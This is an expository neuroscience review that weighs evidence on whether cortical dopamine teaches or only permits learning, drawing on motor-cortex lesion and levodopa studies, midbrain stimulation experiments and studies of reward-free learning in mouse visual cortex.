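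The anatomy would allow such a specific signal. Leemburg and colleagues cite evidence that VTA neurons projecting to M1 don't also project to the nucleus accumbens or prefrontal cortex, and that separate groups of neurons supply the forelimb and hindlimb areas. Bouchard and colleagues cite evidence that some dopamine neurons projecting outside the striatum branch more widely, so the neurons that supply the prefrontal cortex may not be as separate.

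Leemburg and colleagues interpret the activity as permissive, with dopamine keeping M1 in a state in which it can learn. This fits the finding that the neurons are active during improvement but not before or after it. The direction of causation is unclear, however, because the rats that failed to learn may have lacked the dopamine they needed, or their neurons may have stayed quiet because the rats weren't improving. C-fos staining also can't distinguish permission from teaching. C-fos builds up over a whole session, so steadily raised background activity and a series of well-timed bursts could produce the same staining.

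## Whether cortical learning fails without local dopamine

Recordings can show that dopamine in the cortex accompanies learning, but experimenters have to change the dopamine supply to find out whether learning depends on it. For the fourth test, they must do this in the cortex while sparing the striatum. The most thorough attempts have been in the motor cortex of rats. Evidence on the third test, whether the timing and sign of dopamine steer synaptic change, comes mainly from experiments that add dopamine activity at a chosen moment.

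### Removing dopamine from the motor cortex

In *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity*, Molina-Luna, Pekanovic and colleagues (2009) trained rats to reach through a narrow window and take a food pellet from a small post. Each daily session had 100 trials. After a first short session, the researchers injected a toxin into the forelimb area of M1 in the hemisphere controlling the preferred paw. The toxin destroys both dopamine and noradrenaline axons, so they also gave each rat a drug that protected one kind or the other.

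Over the next six days of training, six rats that had lost dopamine axons improved much less than 11 rats with a sham injection. Six rats that had lost noradrenaline axons did not differ reliably from the sham group, although the researchers thought the group too small to exclude a modest effect. The rats without dopamine axons started new trials as promptly as the others, which suggests they were no less motivated. Ten more rats received the toxin only after they had mastered the reach, and their success rate didn't change.

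Blocking dopamine receptors had a similar effect. On the second and third days of training, rats got an injection of one of three drugs into M1 half an hour before the session. Two of the drugs blocked D2 receptors (in seven and six rats) and one blocked D1 receptors (in six). All three groups did worse than eight rats that got salt water, but caught up within three days once the injections stopped. This makes it unlikely that the toxin had impaired learning merely by damaging the tissue. As with the toxin, blocking D2 receptors in five rats that had already learned the skill made no difference.

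The drugs could have leaked from M1 into other regions, so the researchers injected the same amount of one D2 blocker into the dorsal striatum of ten rats and the prefrontal cortex of six. Neither group learned more slowly than its controls. The striatum surely matters for learning to reach, and other experiments have found deficits after larger injections there. But since a full dose in the striatum didn't slow learning, the small amount that might leak there from M1 probably doesn't explain the failure to learn.

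M1 therefore passes a weak form of the fourth test. Local dopamine is necessary for normal learning of this skill, but the rats still learned something after losing much of it. The surviving axons could explain this remaining learning, since the laboratory later estimated that the injections had removed only about 45% of the dopamine supply. Other signals could also partly replace dopamine.

Molina-Luna and colleagues then looked for an effect on synapses in slices of M1 from untrained rats. They stimulated the horizontal connections in the upper layers in a pattern that produces long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength, and repeated this until the response stopped growing.

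| Condition | Response after one round of stimulation (baseline = 100%) | Response after repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 130% | 143% |
| D1 receptors blocked | 114% | 112% |
| D2 receptors blocked | 111% | 111% |

The blockers did not affect ordinary transmission, so they seem to have acted on the synapses' capacity to change. These same connections strengthen when a rat learns to reach, which links the slice experiment to the behavior. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether dopamine teaches the cortex, because the stimulation strengthened the synapses without any reward or burst of dopamine. The experiment also did not test stimulation that weakens synapses.

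### The source of the supply

Two years later, the same laboratory traced the dopamine axons in M1 to their source. The researchers injected a dye into the forelimb area of six rats and counted the dopamine neurons that had taken it up. On average, they found about 630 in the VTA on the same side of the brain (5.4% of the dopamine neurons there), 104 in the opposite VTA, and about 130 in the substantia nigra. In *Topography and collateralization of dopaminergic projections to primary motor cortex in rats*, Hosp, Nolan and Luft (2015) later reported that the forelimb area gets seven times as much of this input as the hindlimb area. They regard the projection as functionally distinct from other dopamine pathways.

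Stimulating the VTA with an electrode for five minutes raised the number of M1 neurons containing c-fos, the marker of recent activity, by about 70%. Injecting dopamine blockers into M1 beforehand cut the number in stimulated rats by 43%, so at least part of this response depended on dopamine acting in the cortex.

The laboratory next destroyed dopamine neurons in the VTA, which removed about 70% of the dopamine supply to M1. Over eight days of training, the 16 lesioned rats did not improve as the eight controls did. Six rats that had reached their best performance before the lesion kept their skill.

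The lesioned rats improved within the first session about as much as the controls, but they apparently failed to carry such gains over to the following days. Slices of prefrontal cortex show a similar pattern. *Neuromodulators and Long-Term Synaptic Plasticity in Learning and Memory* (Bazzari and Parri, 2019) reports that D1 receptors there are essential for maintaining potentiation but not for starting it. The first-day result is consistent with two roles for dopamine in M1. It could be permissive, preserving whatever changes the day's practice produced, or it could teach, by arriving after good reaches and selecting the changes from those reaches to last.

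A VTA lesion alone is a poor test of what dopamine does in M1, because it also deprives the nucleus accumbens and prefrontal cortex of dopamine. The researchers therefore tried to restore dopamine in M1 alone. For the second eight days, seven of the lesioned rats had a pump that delivered levodopa, which neurons convert to dopamine, into the forelimb area. The other nine got fluid without the drug. The rats on levodopa began to learn and did reliably better than those without it, though they never reached the level of the controls. They kept what they had learned after the pumps were removed. So at least part of the deficit seems to have come from the loss of dopamine in M1.

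A weakness of this argument is that levodopa might help any rat to learn, whatever caused its difficulty. The researchers answered that levodopa gave the control rats no additional benefit. But the controls had already trained for eight days, about as long as rats take to reach their best performance on this task, so they may have had little left to learn. Giving levodopa to healthy rats at the start of training would have been a fairer comparison.

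### A network that fails to reorganize

To examine what such animals lose, Ghanayim, Benisty and colleagues (2025) watched neurons in the upper layers of M1 as mice learned a task that required dexterity, in *VTA projections to M1 are essential for reorganization of layer 2-3 network*. The neurons' average activity stayed about the same throughout training, but the time course of their activity and which neurons tended to be active together gradually approached the pattern of an expert animal. The neurons responded to a tone early in training and later signalled whether the attempt had succeeded or failed.

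The researchers also inhibited the dopamine input from the VTA with a chemogenetic method, in which a drug quiets neurons that carry an artificial receptor for it. With the input inhibited, none of these changes took place. Technology Networks' *Dopamine's Role in Learning New Motor Skills Revealed* reports that the mice kept the skills they had already learned, as the rats did.

The loss of the success and failure signals is the most suggestive of these results, because a teaching signal has to carry that information. Dopamine might carry information about success to M1, and the neurons there might come to signal it too. However, the mouse also feels and tastes the outcome, and this sensory information can reach M1 through the thalamus and other areas of the cortex. Dopamine might be needed only for M1 to learn to respond to it. Chemogenetic drugs typically act for an hour or more, so the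 experiment has the same limitation as a lesion, which is that it reduces dopamine bursts and the background level together.

### What untimed levodopa can show

The levodopa experiments could be more informative, because they may have restored the background level of dopamine without restoring the bursts. In both studies the pumps ran day and night, delivering 1.25 micrograms of levodopa per hour in a quarter of a microlitre of fluid. A training session lasted less than half an hour, and the pump ran at the same rate whether the rat took the pellet or knocked it off the post.

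The three-factor rule shows why that matters. Suppose a rat tries two grips 100 times each. The firm grip succeeds 60 times and the loose grip 20, so the average success rate is 40%. If the rat expects that rate throughout, each success produces an error of +0.6 and each failure −0.4. Suppose also that each attempt changes the synapses for that grip by 0.01 times the error.

| Grip | Change from successes | Change from failures | Total with a prediction error | Total with steady dopamine of 0.5 |
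|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | +0.36 | −0.16 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| Loose | +0.12 | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.50 |

If dopamine carries a prediction error, the synapses for the two grips come to differ in strength. If the dopamine level is constant instead, both sets strengthen equally, and M1 learns nothing about which grip is better. If a rat still learns under these conditions, the information about success must come from another source. It might reach M1 through the senses. Or the loop through the basal ganglia might make the firm grip more common, and a Hebbian rule in M1 would then strengthen that grip simply because the rat uses it more often. Ramot, Taschbach and colleagues, in *Motor learning refines thalamic influence on motor cortex*, find that learning also changes how the thalamus, the last stage of that loop, affects M1.

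The first of the two studies seems to support this reading most strongly. Molina-Luna and colleagues gave levodopa to seven rats whose M1 had lost dopamine axons, and within three to four days these rats performed as well as the controls. Seven rats with the same kind of lesion but no levodopa didn't improve. But the direct comparison between the two lesioned groups gave a p-value of 0.13, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Only the untreated group differed reliably from the controls, which is weaker evidence than a reliable difference between the two lesioned groups would be.

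Six days after training ended, when the researchers had removed the pumps, the rats that had been on levodopa still did better on a test than those that had not (p = 0.049). The drug therefore probably helped them learn, rather than just improving their reaching while it was in their brains, although this result is only modest evidence.

Steady levodopa also may not produce steady dopamine, which is the main argument against the permissive reading. Dopamine axons can take up levodopa, turn it into dopamine, store it and release it when they next fire. Perhaps half the dopamine axons in M1 survived the direct injections, and about 30% survived the VTA lesions. If the remaining neurons still fired in bursts after a successful reach, levodopa could have made each burst larger, restoring a teaching signal that had become too weak to support learning.

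The amount of dopamine is also uncertain. In the 2009 study, the pump delivered levodopa with benserazide, which blocks the enzyme that turns levodopa into dopamine. Doctors combine the two because benserazide hardly enters the brain, so it blocks the conversion elsewhere in the body. But in this study the pump emptied directly into the brain, where benserazide might have slowed the conversion that the treatment depended on. The later study used levodopa without benserazide. Neither study measured how much dopamine resulted or how it varied over time.

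The later study suggested that recovery was incomplete either because the levodopa had not spread to all of the depleted tissue or because a continuous supply was an inadequate replacement for the natural one. If the second explanation is right, the background level restored part of the learning, and the rest depended on the timing of the bursts.

Dopamine agonists could help settle the matter because they activate the receptors directly, and axons don't package them for release in bursts. If an agonist delivered at a constant rate restored normal learning in rats with almost no dopamine axons in M1, dopamine there would have to be mainly permissive. For now, the levodopa results slightly favor a permissive role.

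Studies of people can't separate dopamine's effects in the cortex from its effects in the striatum either. Molina-Luna and colleagues cite trials in which levodopa taken by mouth before physiotherapy improved recovery of movement after a stroke, and evidence that people with Parkinson's disease learn skills less well. But both the drug and the disease affect the striatum as well as the cortex.

### Pairing sounds with midbrain stimulation

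Researchers can control the timing of dopamine activity when they add it through stimulation, but not when they use pumps or lesions. In 2001, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, played a 9-kilohertz tone to seven rats and stimulated the VTA with an electrode about half a second or a second after the tone began. They did this for two hours a day over 20 days. They then recorded from many points in the primary auditory cortex, where each neuron responds best to a particular frequency.

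The share of the area that responded best to frequencies near 9 kilohertz had grown from 23% to 33%, while the shares for somewhat higher and lower frequencies had shrunk. A neighboring auditory area, which normally responds poorly to tones, had become sharply tuned to 9 kilohertz. Neither the tone alone nor the stimulation alone had these effects. The pairing also had no effect in three rats that first received drugs blocking D1 and D2 receptors.

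In another three rats, a 4-kilohertz tone came half a second before the stimulation and a 9-kilohertz tone came half a second after it. The area of cortex for 4 kilohertz grew, and the area for frequencies around 9 kilohertz shrank. This is some of the best evidence that dopamine passes the third test. The rats heard both tones equally often and equally close to the stimulation, so only whether a tone came before or after the stimulation can explain why one area grew and the other shrank.

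The result only partly matches what a three-factor rule with an eligibility trace would produce. In the simplest version of the rule, a tone that comes after the dopamine burst has no trace for the burst to act on, so its representation should stay the same. Explaining why it shrank requires something more, such as competition between the tones or a different effect of dopamine when it is already present as a sound arrives. The experiment only added dopamine, so it couldn't show what happens when dopamine falls.

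*Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates* (Arsenault and Vanduffel, 2019) used a similar method in two monkeys to test whether the stimulation would help an animal learn about something it was ignoring. The monkeys judged the color of a tiny square while a faint striped patch appeared elsewhere on the screen. The stripes had one of two orientations, and the patch appeared on the left or the right. One of the four combinations came with VTA stimulation, which began 300 milliseconds after the patch appeared and lasted 200 milliseconds.

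Brain scans showed a larger response to the paired orientation after this training than before, but only when it appeared on the side of the screen where the pairing had occurred. The clearest change was towards the back of the inferotemporal cortex, an area that processes shapes and objects. Before training, a computer program could not use the scans to tell the two orientations apart. Afterwards, it could do so using activity in this area. The primary visual cortex showed no reliable change, which is consistent with its sparse supply of dopamine axons.

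In a second experiment, the researchers paired VTA stimulation with one direction of movement on one side, using a cloud of dots that the monkeys ignored and in which only 2% moved together. Before and after the pairing, they tested how well the monkeys could tell upward from downward motion. In all six rounds, three per monkey, performance on the paired side improved relative to the other side. Part of the difference came from a decline on the unpaired side, probably because the monkeys hadn't practised the task for some time. The monkeys also became more inclined to report the paired direction, so the stimulation seems to have affected their preferences as well as their perception.

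Later studies in the same line of research extend the finding. *Stimulation of the ventral tegmental area induces visual cortical plasticity* looked for the change in neuronal firing, because scans measure neural activity only indirectly. *Electrical stimulation of the macaque ventral tegmental area drives category-selective learning* found that pairing stimulation with images too faint or brief for the animal to notice can produce learning about a whole category.

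### Why the midbrain is the wrong place to test the cortex

These experiments show that VTA activity can change the sensory cortex in a way that depends on what the animal has just seen or heard, but they don't show that dopamine acted in the cortex.

An electrode in the VTA excites dopamine neurons, but also nearby neurons that release other transmitters and axons that pass through. Scheich and Brosch (2014) stimulated 567 sites in and around the dopamine regions of three awake macaques and found that the auditory cortex responded in about 35 milliseconds. Dopamine receptors act through chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which usually take longer, so a faster transmitter probably carried at least the first part of this response.

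Even a method that activates only dopamine neurons would also release dopamine in the striatum and amygdala, and both can influence the cortex. Bazzari and Parri report that driving dopamine release from the VTA changes activity across the brain, even in regions that get few or no axons from it. The VTA also sends axons to other neuromodulatory centers, including the nucleus basalis, which supplies the cortex with acetylcholine. Pairing a tone with stimulation of the nucleus basalis enlarges the tone's cortical representation, as pairing it with VTA stimulation does. The order of tone and stimulation matters for the VTA but not for the nucleus basalis, so acetylcholine is unlikely to explain the whole effect of VTA stimulation, though it could contribute.

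The effect of the stimulation also depends on its settings and the animal's state. In *Frequency- and State-Dependent Network Effects of Electrical Stimulation* (2020), Murris, Arsenault and Vanduffel scanned the brains of two monkeys, awake and under anesthesia, while stimulating the VTA at 10, 20, 50 and 100 pulses per second. A strong train of pulses is therefore not equivalent to a natural burst.

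Blocking dopamine receptors prevented the change in the rats' auditory cortex, but the drugs went into the whole body, so this shows only that dopamine was necessary somewhere. The researchers had also chosen a current strong enough that the rats would repeatedly press a bar to get it, so the first tone predicted something the rats wanted and the second signaled that it was over. The rats may have learned this in the striatum and paid more attention to the first tone as a result, and that attention may have changed the cortex.

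Arsenault and Vanduffel made this explanation less likely in their monkeys by giving them a hard task elsewhere on the screen. The monkeys performed equally well whichever stripes appeared, and the scans showed no change in the areas that direct attention. They still conclude that it is unknown whether the effect depends on dopamine alone. The experiment on M1 that combined VTA stimulation with receptor blockers in the cortex itself avoids much of this difficulty, but it measured a marker of activity instead of learning. Using the same combination in the auditory cortex would improve considerably on giving drugs to the whole animal.

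### Dopamine and synapses in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex has more dopamine axons than the sensory areas, and there is direct evidence that dopamine affects synaptic change there. That evidence doesn't fit the rule for the striatum very well.

In slice experiments reviewed by Bazzari and Parri, a brief application of dopamine weakened synapses in the deep layers of the prefrontal cortex and promoted further weakening when the researchers stimulated them strongly. But if the tissue had been exposed to dopamine beforehand, dopamine promoted strengthening. Dopamine can therefore push prefrontal synapses in either direction, as a teaching signal must, but the direction seems to depend on the earlier background level of dopamine as well as on activity at the synapse. In the striatum, a burst of dopamine just after activity strengthens the synapse, whereas in these slices a burst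 could weaken it, depending on how much dopamine the tissue had recently received.

The amount of dopamine also matters. Bazzari and Parri describe work in which a low dose of amphetamine, which raises dopamine, produced potentiation in the prefrontal cortex, while higher doses impaired it. As with working memory, a moderate amount seems to work best. This fits a permissive signal better than a teaching one, although natural bursts of dopamine may never be large enough to impair potentiation.

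Iwashita (2014), in *Phasic activation of ventral tegmental neurons increases response and pattern similarity*, tested how the timing of dopamine neuron stimulation relative to a visual stimulus affects the prefrontal cortex of awake mice. Stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) produced activity in the upper layers that lasted about 30 seconds and depended on D1 receptors. When the visual stimulus came half a second before the VTA stimulation, prefrontal neurons afterwards responded more strongly to it, and their pattern of activity became more consistent across presentations. Other arrangements of the two didn't have this effect.

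This extends the evidence for timing from the sensory cortex to the prefrontal cortex. It also bears on the objection that cortical dopamine is too slow to teach, because learning depended on whether the visual stimulus came just before a burst, even though the activity after each burst lasted half a minute. But the stimulation was again in the midbrain, so the change may have begun outside the cortex.

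Any effect on a trained animal's behavior is also hard to interpret, because an animal that seems to learn poorly may only have poor working memory. According to *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*, both raising and depleting prefrontal dopamine impair rats' memory for locations over delays of seconds.

In *Tonic or Phasic Stimulation of Dopaminergic Projections to Prefrontal Cortex*, Ellwood and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing whether dopamine teaches the cortex. They stimulated the dopamine axons within the prefrontal cortex of mice that had learned which cues led to food. Steady stimulation made the mice stick to what they had learned even after it had stopped being useful, while bursts made them depart from it. But when bursts replaced food as the outcome of a choice, the mice didn't learn a new link between cue and reward or maintain an old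 one.

If prefrontal dopamine were a reward teaching signal for such choices, a burst after a choice should have made that choice more common. Activating the cell bodies in the VTA does have this kind of effect. The contrast suggests that this sort of learning depends on dopamine in the striatum or another target, and that prefrontal dopamine affects whether an animal persists with a strategy or tries something else. However, this is a single negative result, and the bursts might still have changed prefrontal synapses without affecting these choices. They might also drive learning that takes weeks to appear, as meta-reinforcement learning theory would predict.

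### The missing experiment

A decisive test would both raise and lower dopamine in the cortex alone, for a fraction of a second at the moment of an outcome, and measure whether synapses strengthened or weakened. None of the experiments above did all of this.

M1 would be a good place to try it. Mice could push a joystick left or right and be equally likely to get water either way. The researchers would give the dopamine neurons that project to M1 one light-sensitive protein that makes their axons release dopamine and another that stops the release, then shine light only on M1. A dopamine sensor in the striatum would show whether the signal there stayed normal. The researchers would then follow the synapses that are active during leftward pushes.

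| Change to dopamine in M1 | Synapses for left pushes if dopamine teaches | Synapses for left pushes if dopamine only permits |
|---|---|---|
| Burst just after each left push | Strengthen more than usual | Strengthen as usual |
| The same number of bursts at random times | Show little or no extra strengthening | Strengthen as usual |
| Brief silence just after each left push | Weaken | Strengthen as usual or stay the same |
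| Silence throughout the session | Change little | Change little |

The second column assumes that the background level of dopamine is already high enough to permit learning. If it isn't, a well-timed burst could briefly permit it, and the synapses for left pushes would strengthen more than usual even though dopamine was only permissive. The first row alone would then be misleading. Testing bursts of several sizes would help, because increasing a permissive signal beyond its threshold should have no further effect.

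The third row is the most informative, and it shows that the mouse's choices alone can't reveal how a brief silence affects the synapses. If the silence only prevents strengthening, the synapses for left pushes stay the same while those for right pushes keep strengthening, so the mouse comes to prefer the right. The mouse would also come to prefer the right if the silence weakened the synapses for left pushes. Only measuring the synapses could distinguish the two explanations.

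Experimenters would have to allow for how slowly dopamine is removed from the cortex. At the removal rate Spühler and Hauri used, 1.5 per second, silencing every dopamine axon in the area for half a second would lower dopamine by about 53%. A synapse should easily detect that drop, but natural pauses in their simulation lowered dopamine by less than 10%. If the synapses weakened, the experiment would show that M1 can learn from a dip in dopamine. A separate experiment with smaller reductions would be needed to test whether natural dips are ever deep enough.

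Stimulating axons can also send impulses backwards to the cell body and out along its other branches. Stimulating axons in the prefrontal cortex could therefore release dopamine elsewhere and spoil the comparison. The risk is smaller in M1, because the VTA neurons that supply it apparently don't also supply the nucleus accumbens or prefrontal cortex.

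## What the cortex learns without reward or dopamine

If the cortex learns mostly from its own inputs, animals should learn a lot without reward. Behavioral evidence for this dates back to 1930, when Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second. Food appeared on day 11, and by the next day these rats made about as few errors as the first group. They must already have learned much of the layout, and the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

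The simple temporal-difference rule can't produce that jump. Without food, every reward and value is zero, so the rule has no error to learn from. Once food appears, its value spreads back by about one choice point per run, so the first turn would improve only after about 14 runs. Something else in the rats' brains had recorded which path led where. This may not have been the cortex, since learning about places depends heavily on the hippocampus, which is a separate structure. The learning may also have involved reward, because a rat may enjoy exploring.

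### Mice that only ran past the pictures

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for learning without reward in the visual cortex. Mice with their heads held still ran on a ball through virtual corridors 4 meters long. Photographic textures covered the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. Thirsty "task" mice could then lick a spout for water, but only in the leaf corridor. A second group, which was not thirsty, ran through the same corridors and heard the same sounds but never got water. A third group ran past plain stripes.

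The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time, in the primary visual cortex (V1) and the higher visual areas around it. For each neuron they calculated

d′ = (mean activity with leaves − mean activity with circles) / average standard deviation

A neuron whose activity averages 1.2 for leaves and 0.6 for circles, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, has a d′ of 0.6. Zhong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. They left out all moments when a mouse stood still, which excluded most of the drinking.

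After about two weeks, the share of selective neurons had changed most in the medial areas, nearest the midline. It rose there in the four task mice (p = 0.007) and in the nine unrewarded mice (p = 0.0003), but not in the three mice that had seen only stripes (p = 0.32). In V1, the share hardly changed in any group. The increase therefore depended on seeing those textures and did not require a water reward.

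Next, the researchers introduced a second leaf corridor, made from other parts of the same photograph, and never gave water there. The task mice licked in it at first and stopped after about a week. To measure how similar the two leaf corridors were in the brain, Zhong and colleagues placed each corridor's average activity on a line between the circles and the first leaves. Their similarity index is

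(distance from circles − distance from first leaves) / (sum of the two distances)

Suppose the circles lie at −1 and the first leaves at +1. If the second leaves lie at 0.6, they are 1.6 from the circles and 0.4 from the first leaves, and the index is 0.6. If they lie at 0.1, the index is 0.1. The index was lower in trained mice than in untrained ones, both for the five mice that did the task and for the six that were unrewarded. The visual cortex of the unrewarded mice had come to separate the two leaf corridors even though they had no reward to gain from telling them apart.

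One signal appeared only in the task mice. Some neurons in the anterior visual areas became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the first lick, and their activity dropped when the water came. Training made such neurons more common in task mice (p = 0.007) but not in unrewarded mice (p = 0.71). When the mice stopped expecting water from the second leaves, the signal for those leaves disappeared too. The signal resembles the expected value V in the temporal-difference formula more than the error δ. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning the task may require this signal, but they did not test this.

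A separate experiment tested whether unrewarded exposure helps later learning. Eleven mice ran past the textures for ten days without reward, seven ran past stripes, and five had no such pretraining. All the mice then trained for five days to lick in one of two textured corridors. The table gives the p-values for differences in how well the groups told the corridors apart.

| Comparison | Day 1 (free water) | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
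|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures against no pretraining | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Textures against stripes | 0.54 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Stripes against no pretraining | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Mice pretrained on the textures learned faster than mice without pretraining, but both groups, and a third pretrained on stripes, did well by the end. Part of the early advantage came from general experience with the virtual corridors, because pretraining on stripes also helped on the first day. Mice pretrained on textures did better than those pretrained on stripes on only one day, the first on which they had to lick to get water. An advantage should appear on that day, but the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. With five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The evidence that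 familiarity with particular textures speeds up later learning is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes the visual cortex.

### How much is "most"?

Zhong's summary of the project, *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, concludes that "Most learning is through unsupervised learning." This reasonably describes what the researchers counted, mainly the share of visual neurons that distinguish two textures. But the researchers compared each group with its own earlier state or with untrained mice. They didn't compare the size of the change in rewarded and unrewarded mice, and with only four or five task mice, a moderate extra effect of reward would be easy to miss. The task mice also learned where to lick, which exposure to the textures couldn't have taught them.

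A count of selective neurons can also miss changes in how those neurons work together. A 2026 reanalysis of the recordings, *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, examined three rewarded and three unrewarded mice. It broke the activity down into a few components, each a pattern across neurons with its own time course and its own strength on every trial. After learning, describing the activity took an average of 3 components in rewarded mice and 4.17 in unrewarded mice (p = 0.028). The two largest components accounted for 90% of the explained variation in rewarded mice and 79% in unrewarded mice. The largest components also best separated leaves from circles in the rewarded mice, whereas in the unrewarded mice that information was mostly in the smaller components.

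If this is right, exposure was enough for the visual cortex to distinguish the textures, and reward made the difference more prominent. A more prominent difference could matter for behavior because other neurons could detect it without finely tuned connections. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) also found an effect of reward. Pairing a stimulus with reward made selective neurons in V1 respond to it more reliably.

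The reanalysis is weak evidence by itself, however. Its main tests treat two time windows from the same mouse as separate observations. With three mice per group, the same kind of test could not give a p-value below 0.1 if it counted each mouse only once. Near the corridor entrance, the largest components separated the textures better in the rewarded mice, but the test of whether learning had widened this gap found no reliable effect (p = 0.20). Thirst, whisking or getting ready to lick could also have concentrated the activity in fewer components.

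### Novelty, running and the choice of visual cortex

The unrewarded mice got no water, but they may have found the corridors or the running itself slightly rewarding. New sights can attract animals, and mice run voluntarily. The researchers replaced the running wheels in the cages with tubes, partly in the hope that the mice would run longer on the ball.

The mice that saw stripes also ran in a new virtual world, yet their responses to the leaves and circles did not change, so a general effect of novelty or exercise is not enough to explain the learning. Novelty could still have triggered a permissive signal, one that allowed whichever synapses were active at the time to change. But the leaves and circles were equally new and equally unrewarded, so such a signal would have carried no information about how to tell them apart. The content of the learning would still have come from the images.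 Testing for such a signal would require repeating the exposure while blocking dopamine, or one of the other candidate signals, within the visual cortex.

A larger problem is that findings from the early visual areas may not apply to the whole cortex. These areas have some of the fewest dopamine axons in the cortex, so we would expect them to learn without reward even if dopamine trained the frontal cortex. In rats' motor cortex, where dopamine axons are more common, losing them impaired the learning of a new skill. Most of learning to see may well happen without dopamine, but the same may not be true of learning to reach or plan.

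### Familiarity or prediction

Learning without reward need not involve prediction. A neuron might respond less to a stimulus after repeated exposure. Or a Hebbian rule might group inputs that tend to occur together, without comparing a prediction with what happens next, unlike the self-supervised rule.

Grouping alone can produce useful vision. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, trained an artificial network of 11 layers on 10,000 photographs. Each layer kept only the combinations of its inputs that varied most from image to image. The network had no labels or reward, and it was not trained to predict the next image. Its early layers came to respond to edges and colors, and its later ones to textures and shapes. People saw a set of images that strongly or weakly activated one of its final features, and chose which of two other sets matched.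 They were right 87% of the time for this network, 68% for an untrained one, and 96% for one trained on a million labeled images. A cortex that compressed its inputs this way might show much the same changes Zhong and colleagues found.

A better test would swap items between familiar pairs, as Costa and colleagues did when they studied dopamine in rats' striatum. Every item stays familiar, but D now replaces B after A.

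| What the cortex has learned | Response to B after A | Response to D after A |
|---|---|---|
| Only which items are familiar | Weak | Weak |
| Which item to expect next | Weak | Strong |

Zhong and colleagues rearranged parts of a familiar corridor, and the neurons' responses moved with the images, so the neurons were responding to the images and not to the mouse's position. Evidence of prediction would be extra activity at the points where an unexpected image came next. Neurons in V1 and the lateral visual areas also responded strongly to the second leaves when these were new and less strongly a week later, but familiarity and prediction would both produce this decline. The recordings can therefore separate learning that needs a water reward from learning that doesn't, but they can't identify the learning rule.

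*Unexpected events trigger task-independent signaling in VIP and excitatory neurons* (Najafi, Russo and Lecoq, 2025) analyzed recordings from mice that saw an image every three-quarters of a second, with 5% of the images left out at random. VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory neurons, became strongly active when an image was missing, so the visual cortex must have expected something at that moment. Earlier work on the same task found that these neurons carry no information about the previous image. Their activity is therefore more like a general surprise signal than the detailed errors that self-supervised learning needs.

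More specific evidence for prediction comes from mice running in a virtual tunnel. Jordan and Keller (2023), in *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, compared mice that had grown up in the dark except for sessions in the tunnel, where the walls moved in step with running for some mice and independently of it for others. In the first group, V1 neurons responded less to moving walls when the mouse was running, and the faster it ran, the smaller the response. The second group had no such suppression on average. Familiarity with moving walls can't explain the difference, since both groups had seen them, so the first group had learned how running relates to what they see.

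This experiment shows that the cortex learned a prediction, but it doesn't show that prediction errors drove the synaptic changes. Running and moving walls occurred together, so a Hebbian rule that strengthened inhibition whenever both were present could also have produced the suppression.

### Reward without much dopamine

Information about reward does reach the visual cortex. In *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analyzed electrode recordings from 54 mice that licked for water when a flashing image changed. Of 54,039 neurons in six visual areas, 11,032 (20%) responded differently when the mouse earned water than when it missed a change or passively watched the same images. About two-thirds of these neurons, and 86% of those in V1, fired less with reward.

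Part of the drop at the moment of reward was the end of an earlier rise. When Souza and colleagues moved the baseline back by a second, the median change shrank from −0.13 to −0.04 on an index that runs from −1 to 1. Licking is harder to separate from reward, because the water typically came within 10 milliseconds of a lick. Still, 75% to 89% of the neurons in each area responded differently to rewarded licks than to bouts of unrewarded licking, though the images that followed could account for some of the difference. Souza and colleagues could not tell which chemical, if any, carries the signal, and they recorded from animals that had already learned the task. Reward-related activity is therefore widespread in the visual cortex, but it may not change any synapses.

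The evidence that reward guides one kind of learning in V1 is much stronger. *Vision*, a commentary by Hangya and Kepecs, describes an experiment in which Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear fitted rats with goggles that flashed light into one eye a few seconds before a drop of water. Neurons in V1 learned the delay. Some stayed active from the flash until the water was due, some stayed quiet during that time, and others fired most at the expected time.

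*Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes* reports that cues for neutral events produced lasting activity in V1, but that activity did not mark the delay between cue and event, and training with unpleasant outcomes suppressed it. A cortex that learned only by prediction should learn the timing of any regular event, whether or not it mattered to the animal, so reward seems to have a special role in this case.

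The signal appears to be acetylcholine, which reaches V1 from the basal forebrain. Chubykin, Roach and colleagues (2013), in *A Cholinergic Mechanism for Reward Timing within Primary Visual Cortex*, found that V1 needs this input to learn the timing of a reward, but not to express timing it has already learned. They also reproduced the effect in slices of V1 by stimulating incoming fibers and then activating one family of acetylcholine receptors after a fixed delay. The neurons' responses to the stimulation lengthened to match the delay, so the learning can take place in V1 itself.

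Hangya and Kepecs describe a later experiment in which Liu and colleagues replaced the water reward with a laser that activated basal forebrain axons in V1 after a flash of light to one eye. The V1 neurons learned the delay between the flash and the laser as they would with water, and further training with a shorter or longer delay changed their responses again. Activating only cells that release acetylcholine also worked. However, some VIP neurons in V1 release acetylcholine too, and the laser probably activated them as well.

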